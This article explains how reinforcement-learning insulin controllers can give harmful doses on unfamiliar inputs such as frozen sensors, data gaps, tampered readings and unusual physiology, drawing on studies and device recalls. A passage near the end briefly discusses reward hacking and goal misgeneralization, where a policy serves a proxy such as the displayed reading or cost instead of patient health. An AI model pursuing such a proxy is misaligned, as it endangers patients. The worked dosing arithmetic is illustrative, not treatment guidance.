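# Reinforcement-learning controllers that act harmfully on unexpected inputs, with insulin dosing as the example

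## How a learned insulin controller works

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. This suits tasks in which each action changes the situation for the next one, such as steering a robot or dosing a drug. A controller trained this way can do well in every test its developers run and still respond dangerously to an input unlike those in its training. Insulin dosing for diabetes clearly illustrates the problem because the controller outputs a single number, the dose, and too large a dose can kill, and nobody can remove the insulin once it is in the body.

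In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into the body's cells. People with the condition have to take insulin for life, and the amount they need changes with food, exercise, stress and illness. Too little insulin causes hyperglycaemia (blood glucose above 180 milligrams per decilitre, or mg/dL), which damages organs over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (below 70 mg/dL), which in severe cases leads to coma or death.

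### The loop of sensor, algorithm and pump

An automated system uses a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports glucose about every five minutes. An algorithm uses recent readings to choose a dose of rapid-acting insulin, which a pump delivers under the skin. The system is called "closed loop" because the algorithm then receives new readings that reflect the effects of earlier doses. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag behind blood glucose, most noticeably after meals and during exercise, when glucose changes quickly.

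Insulin is delivered as a steady background supply, called basal insulin, which the body needs even without food, and as extra doses, called boluses, for meals or high readings. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) describes how most marketed systems adjust the basal supply automatically but still depend on the user to announce meals. In *The CRUMB study*, a 2026 trial in adolescents using closed-loop systems, glucose rose by an average of 30.9 mg/dL in the two hours after an announced breakfast and by 71.5 mg/dL after an unannounced one.

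A person dosing by hand calculates the mealtime insulin dose, or bolus, by adding two amounts. The first is the carbohydrate in the meal divided by a carbohydrate ratio (the grams that one unit of insulin covers). The second is current glucose minus target glucose, divided by a correction factor (the fall in glucose expected from one unit). For a meal of 60 grams and a ratio of 10 grams per unit, the first amount is 6 units. If glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120 and the correction factor is 50, the second is 2 units, so the bolus is 8 units. This and all later dosing arithmetic is illustrative and is not a guide to treatment.

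Suppose the same person checks again an hour later and sees 240 mg/dL. The correction term alone now gives 2.4 more units, but much of the first 8 units hasn't acted yet. This remaining insulin is called the insulin on board, and a dosing rule that ignores it will stack one correction on top of another. A crude remedy is to allow no correction for three hours after a meal. A more precise one is to estimate the insulin on board and subtract it from the correction.

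### Why an overdose is hard to undo

According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026), rapid-acting insulin begins to work 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and peaks after one to two hours. Its effect then fades over further hours. A controller that decides every five minutes has made another 12 to 24 decisions by the time a dose reaches full strength. If the dose was too large, the readings that would show this arrive late, and sensor lag delays them further.

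At that point, the pump can stop delivering insulin, which removes the basal supply and slowly eases the fall, but it cannot withdraw what is already under the skin. Consider someone at 120 mg/dL who receives 2 unneeded units with no food. At a correction factor of 50, their glucose would be expected to fall eventually by 100 mg/dL, to 20. Someone has to counter the insulin with carbohydrate, about 20 grams at the ratio used above, or with glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release its stored glucose. Some experimental systems carry glucagon in a second reservoir, but ordinary insulin pumps do not. *Pen-administered low-dose dasiglucagon vs usual care* reports a trial of a glucagon-like drug for 24 pump users. A controller can correct a dose that was too small five minutes later, but correcting one that was too large requires a person who is awake, notices and eats.

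### One controller in detail

Conventional controllers handle these delays with explicit formulas. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose and picks the dose predicted to keep it closest to the target. Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-built formula with a policy, a trained function that turns what the controller observes into an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) is an early, well-documented example, and most later work shares its components.

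The policy's observation at each step consists of the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 96 numbers in all. It includes no meal announcement and nothing about exercise or illness. The action is a dose of insulin for the next five minutes. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1. Fox and colleagues treated every negative value as no insulin and scaled the positive values to the individual patient, so that the largest possible dose in one step is roughly a normal meal bolus. Half of the output range therefore means no insulin, which biases the policy towards sparing use. The scaling does not prevent a second meal-sized dose five minutes after the first, so avoiding one depends entirely on what the policy has learned.

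Training needs a score, called the reward, and Fox and colleagues used the negative of a glucose risk index that other researchers had published in 2007. The index assigns a risk to every glucose level, and the risk increases much faster as glucose falls too low than as it rises too high. A level of 70 mg/dL, the edge of hypoglycaemia, has a risk of 25, and so does 280 mg/dL, which is 100 mg/dL above the threshold for hyperglycaemia. The policy is trained to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with each five-minute step counting 1% less than the one before. A low reading four hours away therefore still carries about 62% of the weight of one now, enough for the late effects of a dose to matter.

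This reward was always negative, and the simulation ended when glucose reached a lethal level, so a policy could collect fewer penalties by killing the simulated patient quickly. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for any run in which glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, adjusts several neural networks together. The critic learns from a store of past steps to estimate how much reward will follow from a given dose in a given situation. The actor, which is the policy, shifts towards doses with high estimates, while a bonus for variety keeps it trying alternatives. Training from scratch took 300 rounds of 20 simulated days for each patient, or more than 16 years of simulated life. The network was then fixed, and in the tests it returned its average dose for each situation.

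Without meal announcements, the policy has to infer meals from the shape of the glucose curve. Its post-meal insulin peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 minutes for a PID controller. It responds faster because it treats a certain pattern of rising readings as evidence of a meal, and in the training data that pattern nearly always did follow a meal.

### The simulated patients and the measures of success

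An untrained policy could harm people, so it learned by trial and error in the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how the liver produces glucose, the gut absorbs it and injected insulin lowers it. Fox and colleagues used an open-source version with 30 virtual patients: 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults, whose insulin needs range from 16 to 60 units a day. Thirteen numbers describe the state of each simulated body at any moment, but the policy receives only the noisy sensor reading and the insulin record. A random schedule varies the number, size and timing of meals. Unlike real people, the virtual patients never eat in response to low glucose.

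Researchers judge such a controller mainly by time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, together with the shares of time below and above those limits. The average of the risk index adds a measure that weighs lows more heavily. Over 3,000 test days per virtual patient, Fox and colleagues obtained these median results:

| Controller | Meals announced | Risk index | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
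|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 24.7% |
| Learned policy | no | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 26.2% |
| Hand-dosing rule | yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.60% | 23.9% |
| PID | yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 18.7% |
| Learned policy | yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.00% | 22.4% |

The learned policy and PID keep glucose in range for nearly the same share of time. The learned policy produces fewer lows but somewhat more time above 180 mg/dL, as expected from a reward that penalises lows more heavily. The comparison is fair because the researchers tuned the PID controllers to minimise the same risk index. They also trained a version that received the simulator's thirteen true state variables, and its median risk was 3.58, against 6.50 for the policy that used only sensor and insulin data. Much of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from information missing from the observations. The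 medians do not reflect the worst runs, and glucose fell below 5 mg/dL in a small fraction of runs.

### Learned dosing in people

As of 2026, most published learned controllers have been tested only on simulated patients or old patient records. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of learned and conventional algorithms for unannounced meals and found that a substantial part of the evidence came from simulation. *Personalized Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* presents a dose adviser that its developers think performed well enough in simulation to justify a first trial in humans. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and training efficiency among the obstacles that have kept such methods out of clinical use.

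Training on records of real patients is more realistic, but the records show only what happened after the doses those patients received, so the effect of any other dose has to be estimated. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a policy on eight weeks of data from 12 people. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used the hospital records of 5,228 patients. No patient received a dose from this second policy. The study instead compared its doses with the hourly doses that two endocrinologists said they would have given to a handful of other patients. In the first test group, the policy's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, while the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97.

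Marketed pumps mainly use the conventional methods. For example, Medtronic built its hybrid system on PID, and the CamAPS FX system runs an MPC algorithm, according to *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*. These methods set a respectable standard for a new controller to beat. In a crossover trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, personalised MPC kept participants' glucose in range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for PID.

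The best-known human test of reinforcement learning for insulin dosing was in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called RL-DITR, built from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would change. The dosing policy was trained on that network's predictions and also learned to imitate doctors' prescriptions, to keep its doses within a reasonable range. Sixteen inpatients were then treated according to its recommendations for five days. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL) and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below range was almost unchanged, at 1.2% and 1.3%, and no severe hypoglycaemia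 occurred.

Those are good numbers, but the trial had no control group, and people admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control often improve whoever sets the dose. Doctors also reviewed the policy's recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them, so the results reflect the policy combined with a physician's power to reject its doses. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, by a partly overlapping team, that did include a comparison. It randomised 149 inpatients and measured 76.4% time in range with the software and 73.6% with senior physicians, a difference well within chance. Doctors again confirmed each dose, and the paper describes the software as machine learning but doesn't call it reinforcement learning.

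The type 1 diabetes trial that most resembles a test of reinforcement learning used a neural network trained to copy a standard MPC controller. At the University of Virginia, 15 adults used this "neural-net artificial pancreas" and the MPC controller for 20 hours each, in random order. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report time in range as 86.08% with the network and 87.25% with MPC; Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report 86.1% and 87.5%. Similar results were expected, because the developers had trained the network to reproduce the MPC controller's output over about 4.5 million simulated days. Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour, and the network needed about a sixth of the computing time. Because the network did not learn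 to dose by trial and error, its success is weak evidence about policies that do.

Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management published between 2020 and 2025, and describe none of the systems as reinforcement learning. But one registered crossover trial in 16 adults, scheduled for February to July 2025, adds a bolus component trained by reinforcement learning to an existing automated controller called AIDANET, according to Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. Participants first spend a week at home on the existing controller, then three days and two nights in a hotel, according to TrialX's listing of the same title.

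## What makes an input unexpected

A trained policy returns a dose for any 96 numbers it receives, including numbers that no living patient could produce. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, point out that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms always give an output, without a warning when the input is strange. They also found no settled definition of an "unknown" input in this field. An object is clearly new to a program that labels photographs if it is missing from the program's fixed list of labels, but a dosing policy has no such list, and usually nobody can look up the correct dose for a given history. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also notes the lack of a settled definition and adds that earlier studies each deal with only some of the causes of unknown inputs.

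### The training distribution

A workable definition of an unexpected input starts from the histories that training produced. Fox and colleagues' policy observes a history, *h*, of 48 glucose readings and 48 doses. During training, these histories come from the virtual patient's equations, the random meal schedule, the sensor noise and the policy's own doses. Together, these determine the training distribution, *p(h)*, which gives the probability of each history.

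The policy's own doses can also make an input unexpected, because they affect the patient's next readings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives this as the main difference from image recognition, where a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. One unusual dose can lead to readings that were rare in training, and the policy then has to choose the next dose based on them.

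The strictest definition, which counts a history as unfamiliar unless training produced exactly that history, is useless in practice because almost every history that a patient generates would be unfamiliar. The simulated sensor reports whole numbers from 40 to 400, which allows more than 10^122 different sequences of 48 readings, and training from scratch covered about 1.7 million steps. Most of the new histories are harmless because they closely resemble histories that training did produce. The definition does have some appeal for safety, as Haider and colleagues note, because developers would already know how the policy behaves on every familiar input.

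An unfamiliar input is therefore a history that is very unlikely under *p(h)*, and someone has to choose the threshold. Haider and colleagues followed a common convention and set it so that 99% of ordinary data counts as familiar. At that setting, a controller that decides 288 times a day would class about three ordinary histories a day as unfamiliar.

A controller may handle one unfamiliar input well and act dangerously on another. Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under training conditions. They also tested the policy in three situations that were new to it. The arm succeeded 89 times when the box started near the edge of the table, and 14 times when the box was twice as large in each dimension. When the box slid across the table, the arm dropped it dangerously in 68 of 100 attempts.

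### Familiar numbers, false numbers and different bodies

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends only on its numbers, not on whether they are accurate or how the patient's body responds to insulin. A misleading input looks ordinary but misstates the patient's condition, as when a sensor reads a steady 170 mg/dL while the true level is 110. An ordinary, accurate input can also come from a patient whose body responds to insulin differently from the virtual patients used in training, so the same dose has a different effect.

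*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) has names for part of this division: "sensory anomaly" for a change in what the policy observes, and "semantic anomaly" for a change in how the world responds to its actions. A review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), illustrates the same split with a self-driving car. Driving at night after training in daytime changes what the car observes, and a different tyre grip changes how it moves.

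In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide the possible changes more finely, into changes in the starting situation, how the true state becomes an observation, how hardware or software runs the policy, how the state responds to actions, and the reward. None of the studies they mapped tested a change in how the state becomes an observation, so a method described as "robust to distribution shift" may never have been tested with a broken sensor.

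The patient with a different body is harder to detect, because no detector that uses only the current observation can identify them. Suppose two adults have each spent four hours at a steady 180 mg/dL on the same basal rate, so the policy receives the same 96 numbers from both. One has a correction factor of 50, like the patients in training, and the other has a correction factor of 120. One unit of insulin would eventually bring the first adult to 130 mg/dL and the second to 60, which is hypoglycaemia. A detector produces the same output for the same input, so it can flag the more sensitive adult only by also flagging the ordinary one. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two people.

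A four-hour history often contains clues because it shows how glucose moved after earlier doses. But a steep fall could also occur in an ordinary patient who ate less than usual, and after a quiet night the history may not include a bolus. The response to the next dose provides the clearest evidence.

In a simple example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. The probability then changes to 0.3, and the camera starts producing a mirror image. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the change can't be detected from the observations until the robot moves and its image moves in the opposite direction. A robot can usually run this test safely, but a dosing policy would have to run it by giving insulin, which could harm the patient.

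Differences of this kind between patients are large enough to worsen glucose control. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies on one virtual patient per group and tested them on nine others. The patients varied in insulin sensitivity, absorption and clearance, none of which the policies could observe directly. For seven of the eight training algorithms, average time in the target glucose range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients, while the eighth performed badly on all patients.

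### Sorting the insulin cases

| Situation | What differs from training | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen physiology | How the body responds to insulin | Accurate and often ordinary readings |
| Unannounced meal | Food that the policy was not told about | Accurate readings, but a false record of meals if the policy relies on announcements |
| Exercise | Glucose falls further for the same insulin | Accurate readings, ordinary at first |
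| Sensor fault | The link between glucose and the reading | Misleading readings, which may become unfamiliar |
| Missing data | A gap in the history | Depends on how the software fills the gap |
| Tampered reading | Someone has altered the number | Misleading readings, by design |
| Leaking infusion site | Recorded doses do not reach the body | Accurate readings and a false insulin record |

Whether a meal is unexpected depends on how the developers trained the policy. Fox and colleagues trained one version without meal announcements, using simulated days that all included unannounced meals, so an ordinary lunch is an expected input for that version. For a policy trained with announcements, the lack of one indicates that nobody has eaten, which makes an unannounced lunch unexpected. Exercise is more clearly unexpected, because the simulation Fox and colleagues describe includes no physical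 activity.

One sensor fault is the "compression low", a sharp false drop in readings followed by a quick rebound, which can happen when someone lies on the sensor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) reproduced this in simulation, with readings up to 30 mg/dL too low for up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day. Developers can add a fault to the training distribution only if they have thought of it. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, sensor readings far above the true value increase the risk of hypoglycaemia, and readings below it increase the risk of hyperglycaemia.

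When data are missing, the problem the policy faces depends on how the software fills the gap. In one of Mittag and colleagues' tests, zeros replace the missing values. For an insulin policy, a glucose reading of zero is plainly unfamiliar because it lies outside the sensor's range. If the software repeats the last reading, the sensor looks frozen. If it draws a straight line across the gap, the history is smooth and believable but may be wrong. Late data can be just as hard to recognise. Mittag and colleagues note that delayed observations are all normal, so a detector that only scores how common an observation is cannot pick them out.

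An attacker can aim for the same effect. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes altered readings that are physiologically possible but cause a glucose-management app to misjudge the patient's level. *GlucOS* (2024), which presents a security design for automated insulin delivery, considers an attacker who never touches the sensor or the pump. For example, a restaurant could serve amounts of carbohydrate chosen to make the learned model respond badly, even though every sensor reading would be accurate.

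The controller's record of past insulin doses can also be wrong. *DiabAgent* (2026) tested an AI agent, which was not a reinforcement-learning policy, on a simulated adolescent whose infusion site leaked repeatedly and whose sensor sometimes drifted upwards. At one point, only 15% of the insulin was getting through. The agent mostly attributed the weak response to unreported food or changing insulin needs. It replaced the infusion set once, after about 13 hours, which stopped the leak. When the leak returned, the agent kept adding insulin, and it requested 60 boluses in total. The simulated patient had prolonged high glucose but never fell below 70 mg/dL.

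### A sensor frozen at 300 mg/dL

A frozen sensor is a good test of these definitions. Suppose it sticks at 300 mg/dL shortly after a meal, while true glucose starts to fall. The first few frozen readings are misleading but not yet unfamiliar, because virtual patients often pass through 300 after eating, and glucose near its peak barely changes from one reading to the next.

Two hours later, 24 of the 48 readings are exactly 300. If the policy has responded with large doses, the other half of the observation shows insulin that should have started to lower glucose long ago. Training never produced this combination. A large meal could keep a simulated patient's glucose roughly level despite that much insulin, but sensor noise would still make the readings vary. The history is now both misleading and unfamiliar, although each reading in it is common and each dose may be too.

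The definition therefore has to cover whole histories, because a check on the latest reading alone would accept a reading of 300 every time. Nasvytis and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier detection research, which mostly added independent random errors at each step. Real faults tend to persist, as when a smudge on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way. Some tests of insulin controllers include persistent faults. *KnowSafe* (2023), for example, has a "Hold" fault that repeats one sensor value for a set number of steps.

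Whether a stuck sensor's readings are unexpected also depends on the value at which it sticks. The simulated sensor reads no higher than 400, so a working sensor can report 400 repeatedly when the true glucose is very high. A sensor stuck at 400 could therefore resemble a working one for much longer than a sensor stuck at 300.

### Problems that look similar

Several other failures can also lead to a harmful dose, and they need different remedies. One is a badly specified reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses Fox and colleagues' glucose task as a test case, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a version in which the reward favours lower spending on insulin and hospital visits over the patient's health. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar set-up. A policy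 trained on such a reward gives too little weight to the patient's health even on familiar inputs, so developers can find the fault by testing under training conditions, provided they measure health and not cost.

A wrongly learned goal is more relevant here, because it often shows only in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies policies that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue something other than the reward they were trained on. In an example from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy kept skilfully collecting keys when most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contrasts this with a "capability generalization failure", in which the policy is incompetent in the new setting.

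In insulin dosing, a wrong goal can be hard to tell apart from a mistaken belief about the patient. A policy might have learned to bring the displayed reading to target, which in training nearly always meant bringing the patient's glucose to target. When the sensor freezes, the reading no longer tracks the patient's glucose, and the resulting overdose could reflect either problem. An external limit on the dose works the same way in both cases.

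Unsafe exploration is harm done while the algorithm is still trying out doses. Fox and colleagues ran this stage only on virtual patients. The harmful doses discussed here come from a trained policy that no longer experiments.

Failures on unfamiliar inputs are harder to distinguish from rare failures on familiar ones. Some of Fox and colleagues' test runs ended with glucose below 5 mg/dL, although the patients and meal schedule were the same as in training. Haider and colleagues offer a practical way to distinguish the two, based on whether enough testing in the training environment could in principle reveal the failure. Such testing could reveal failures caused by too little exploration or incomplete learning, but not those caused by a change in the environment, because the training environment doesn't include that change.

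### Two device failures

Two recent failures of diabetes devices show that such inputs occur outside simulations. Neither involved reinforcement learning.

The first recall concerned insulin pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. Their Control-IQ+ software doses by a fixed rule. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology*, if the software predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, it calculates the correction needed to reach 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it. Version 7.9 had a defect in how it filled gaps in the sensor data. When the reading at the start or end of a gap was above 255 mg/dL, the software could calculate the wrong glucose trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. Its notices, *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) and *Class 1 Device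 Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), cover 148 pumps and warn of severe hypoglycaemia and hyperglycaemia, but give no number of injuries.

A wrong trend can produce a wrong dose. With a correction factor of 50, and ignoring insulin on board, a forecast of 260 mg/dL leads to 60% of 3 units, or 1.8 units. If the correct forecast was 190 mg/dL, the rule would have given about 1 unit. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and let the pump deliver their programmed doses. The fault was in a specific piece of software, which engineers can find and correct. A learned policy has no single rule to repair, because its response to a gap is spread across the weights of a neural network.

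The second failure was in the sensor. Abbott (2025) announced in November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, and traced the problem to one production line. About 3 million of the affected sensors were in the United States. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. A falsely low reading can lead people to eat carbohydrate they don't need or skip insulin they do need, so the harm is high blood glucose, the opposite of what an insulin overdose causes.

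These sensors can be connected to insulin delivery devices. The injury figures show that misleading readings reach patients and can do serious harm, but not how often a controller was involved, because they do not separate people on automated systems from people who dosed by hand. Other evidence shows that conventional controllers mishandle false lows. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* reports on a child whose closed-loop system repeatedly reduced or suspended insulin after false low readings, many of them compression lows, and whose glucose often rebounded too high afterwards. This is a single patient, but *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes the same response as frequent among glucose controllers.

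### The argument in four premises

The case for checking a learned controller's doses while it is in use rests on four premises:

1. **Such inputs will occur.** Sensors fail, data go missing and bodies differ. The device failures above support this premise directly.
2. **A trained policy may respond harmfully.** This needs evidence of its own, because a policy can meet an unfamiliar input and still choose a safe dose.
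3. **Training cannot rule this out.** Developers can add known faults and more varied patients to the simulation, which reduces the risk. They cannot add what they have not foreseen, and good results under training conditions do not show how the policy will behave elsewhere.
4. **An external check can prevent enough harm to justify its cost.** A rule that blocks dangerous doses will sometimes block necessary ones, and too little insulin is harmful too. The argument fails if the check withholds more benefit than the harm it prevents.

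## Why a policy can answer an unfamiliar input with a harmful dose

Training adjusts a network until its doses score well on the histories that occur during training. The network also computes a dose for any other history, but training has not scored that dose. Whether it is dangerous depends on how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data and on how a wrong dose affects later readings.

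### Two dosing rules that no score can separate

Take a policy that receives a single number, the current glucose reading *G*, and consider two possible rules for the dose in units:

*f*1(*G*) = max(0, (*G* − 120)/50)

*f*2(*G*) = *f*1(*G*) + max(0, (60 − *G*)/10)

The rule *f*1 is the ordinary correction for a target of 120 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50. The extra term in *f*2 is zero whenever *G* is 60 or more.

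| Reading (mg/dL) | Dose under *f*1 | Dose under *f*2 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 180 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose glucose never went below 60 mg/dL in training. Both rules then produce the same doses, later readings and rewards, so no score can separate them, however the developers define it. If the sensor later loses its signal and the software records the missing reading as 0, the patient gets no insulin under *f*1 but 6 units under *f*2, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

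Both rules are small neural networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *f*1 needs one such unit and *f*2 needs two. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the score. The second unit in *f*2 outputs zero on every training input, so it has no effect on the score and training doesn't change its weights. It could be left over from the network's random starting weights. Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would eventually remove the unit, but only because it doesn't affect the score.

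A developer could find this fault in seconds by plotting the dose against the reading. Nobody can plot a policy with 96 inputs this way, and a fault may appear only for particular combinations of readings and past doses.

### What networks do beyond their data

Training permits a function like *f*2, but trained networks usually behave more regularly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and examined their predictions outside the training range. These predictions quickly became almost perfectly linear along any line leading away from the origin. For a simplified case, a very wide two-layer network trained in tiny steps, they proved that the slope approaches a constant as the distance from the origin grows.

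Continuing in a straight line beyond the training data gives the right answer when the correct rule is also a straight line. Above the target, the correction dose rises in a straight line with glucose, so a network that has learned the rule from readings up to 300 mg/dL may well give a sensible dose at 350. But Xu and colleagues could guarantee this only when the training data vary in every direction. Glucose histories don't, because successive readings move together, and no ordinary history has a reading of 0 followed five minutes later by one of 150.

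Suppose part of a policy multiplies the difference between the last two glucose readings by 0.05 and adds the result to the insulin dose. A rise of 10 mg/dL in five minutes then adds 0.5 units, which is a reasonable response to the start of a meal. If the earlier reading is missing and the software has recorded it as 0, a latest reading of 150 adds 7.5 units. The policy applies the same rule to both pairs of numbers, although the difference in the second pair doesn't measure a change in glucose.

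How a network behaves outside its training range depends on the units it is built from. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to compute *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. The network of sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in training was 9. The network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, also grew in a roughly straight line and gave about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

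Fox and colleagues' insulin policy is closer to the sigmoid case. It uses gated recurrent units, which process the history one step at a time and keep their internal values between −1 and 1. Its output therefore levels off on extreme inputs, at a value that no training example has set. A final tanh function then maps the result to the policy's output range of −1 to 1. If the largest dose is 8 units, tanh inputs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 give doses of about 3.7, 6.1, 7.7 and 8.0 units. An input that pushes the value entering tanh far from zero therefore produces either no insulin or nearly the largest dose, depending on whether that value is negative or positive.

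Without this bound, extrapolating in a straight line could produce a dose of 50 units. The bound limits each dose but not the total. The way developers convert the policy's output into a dose also affects the risk. For one virtual child, when Fox and colleagues removed the half of the output range that means "no insulin", the share of test runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL rose from 0% to 6.6%.

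Recent work tries to limit how far a policy's output can drift. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy with a reference rule at a distance *d* from a known training state. They prove that the gap between the two outputs is at most

δ + ε*d* + (*L*/2)*d*²

where δ is the gap at the known state, ε is the difference in slope there, and *L* limits how quickly the slopes can diverge. For a dosing policy with δ = 0.1 units, ε = 0.01 units per mg/dL and *L* = 0.0002, the limit is 2.1 units at a distance of 100 mg/dL and 6.1 units at 200. The proof assumes that the slope changes smoothly. The bend in *f*2 at 60 breaks that assumption, as would a bend in any ReLU network. The limit is also only as useful as the reference. By default Zhang and colleagues use the policy's own straight-line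 continuation, and a policy can stay close to that while giving the wrong dose.

They also simulated a controller that decides how long buses wait at stops. They trained it at normal passenger demand and tested it at up to 50 times that level. More stable training accounted for most of the improvement over an earlier method, and no output-layer design was best in all conditions. The results suggest that changing the output layer is not a general remedy, but they are weak evidence about the worst dose an insulin policy might give, because the tests measured average performance in a bus network.

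### Doses that nobody tried

A policy can also learn a harmful dose because its training relied on a wrong estimate from the critic, which learns only from doses that were actually given. Suppose the right dose to bring a patient from 250 to 120 mg/dL is 2.6 units, but hospital records for patients at 250 mg/dL contain only doses of up to 2 units. Within those records, larger doses led to better results. A critic that extends this trend rates 8 units above 2, although 8 units would eventually lower glucose by 400 mg/dL. The policy then shifts towards 8 units.

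*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this effect in simulated robot tasks. In four sets of recorded data, the average size of an action was between 62% and 84% of the maximum. The actions that the trained critics rated highest averaged between 95% and 99% of the maximum. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a common range, hardly changed this result.

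Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose value the critic has overestimated, so the critic's errors do not cancel out. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes this as a controller "exploiting" the inaccuracies of its learned component. Underestimating a dose's value does less harm, since the policy then avoids that dose.

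The danger is greatest for policies trained on fixed records, such as the hospital data that Desman and colleagues used. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such an algorithm cannot try an action to check its estimate, so many methods penalise actions far from the data. A policy trained in a simulator can try 8 units on a virtual patient, and the resulting crash in blood glucose corrects the critic, but only for situations the simulator produces.

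### No warning comes with the dose

Haider and colleagues point out that a policy gives no warning when an input is unfamiliar. This is because a network performs the same operation on an unfamiliar input as on a familiar one, as Rocha and colleagues explain.

For each history, the network in Fox and colleagues' policy outputs the centre and spread of a range of possible doses. Training sets the spread to balance reward against variety in the doses, and nothing ties it to how familiar the history is. So although the spread looks like a measure of doubt, it can't be relied on to show that an input is unfamiliar.

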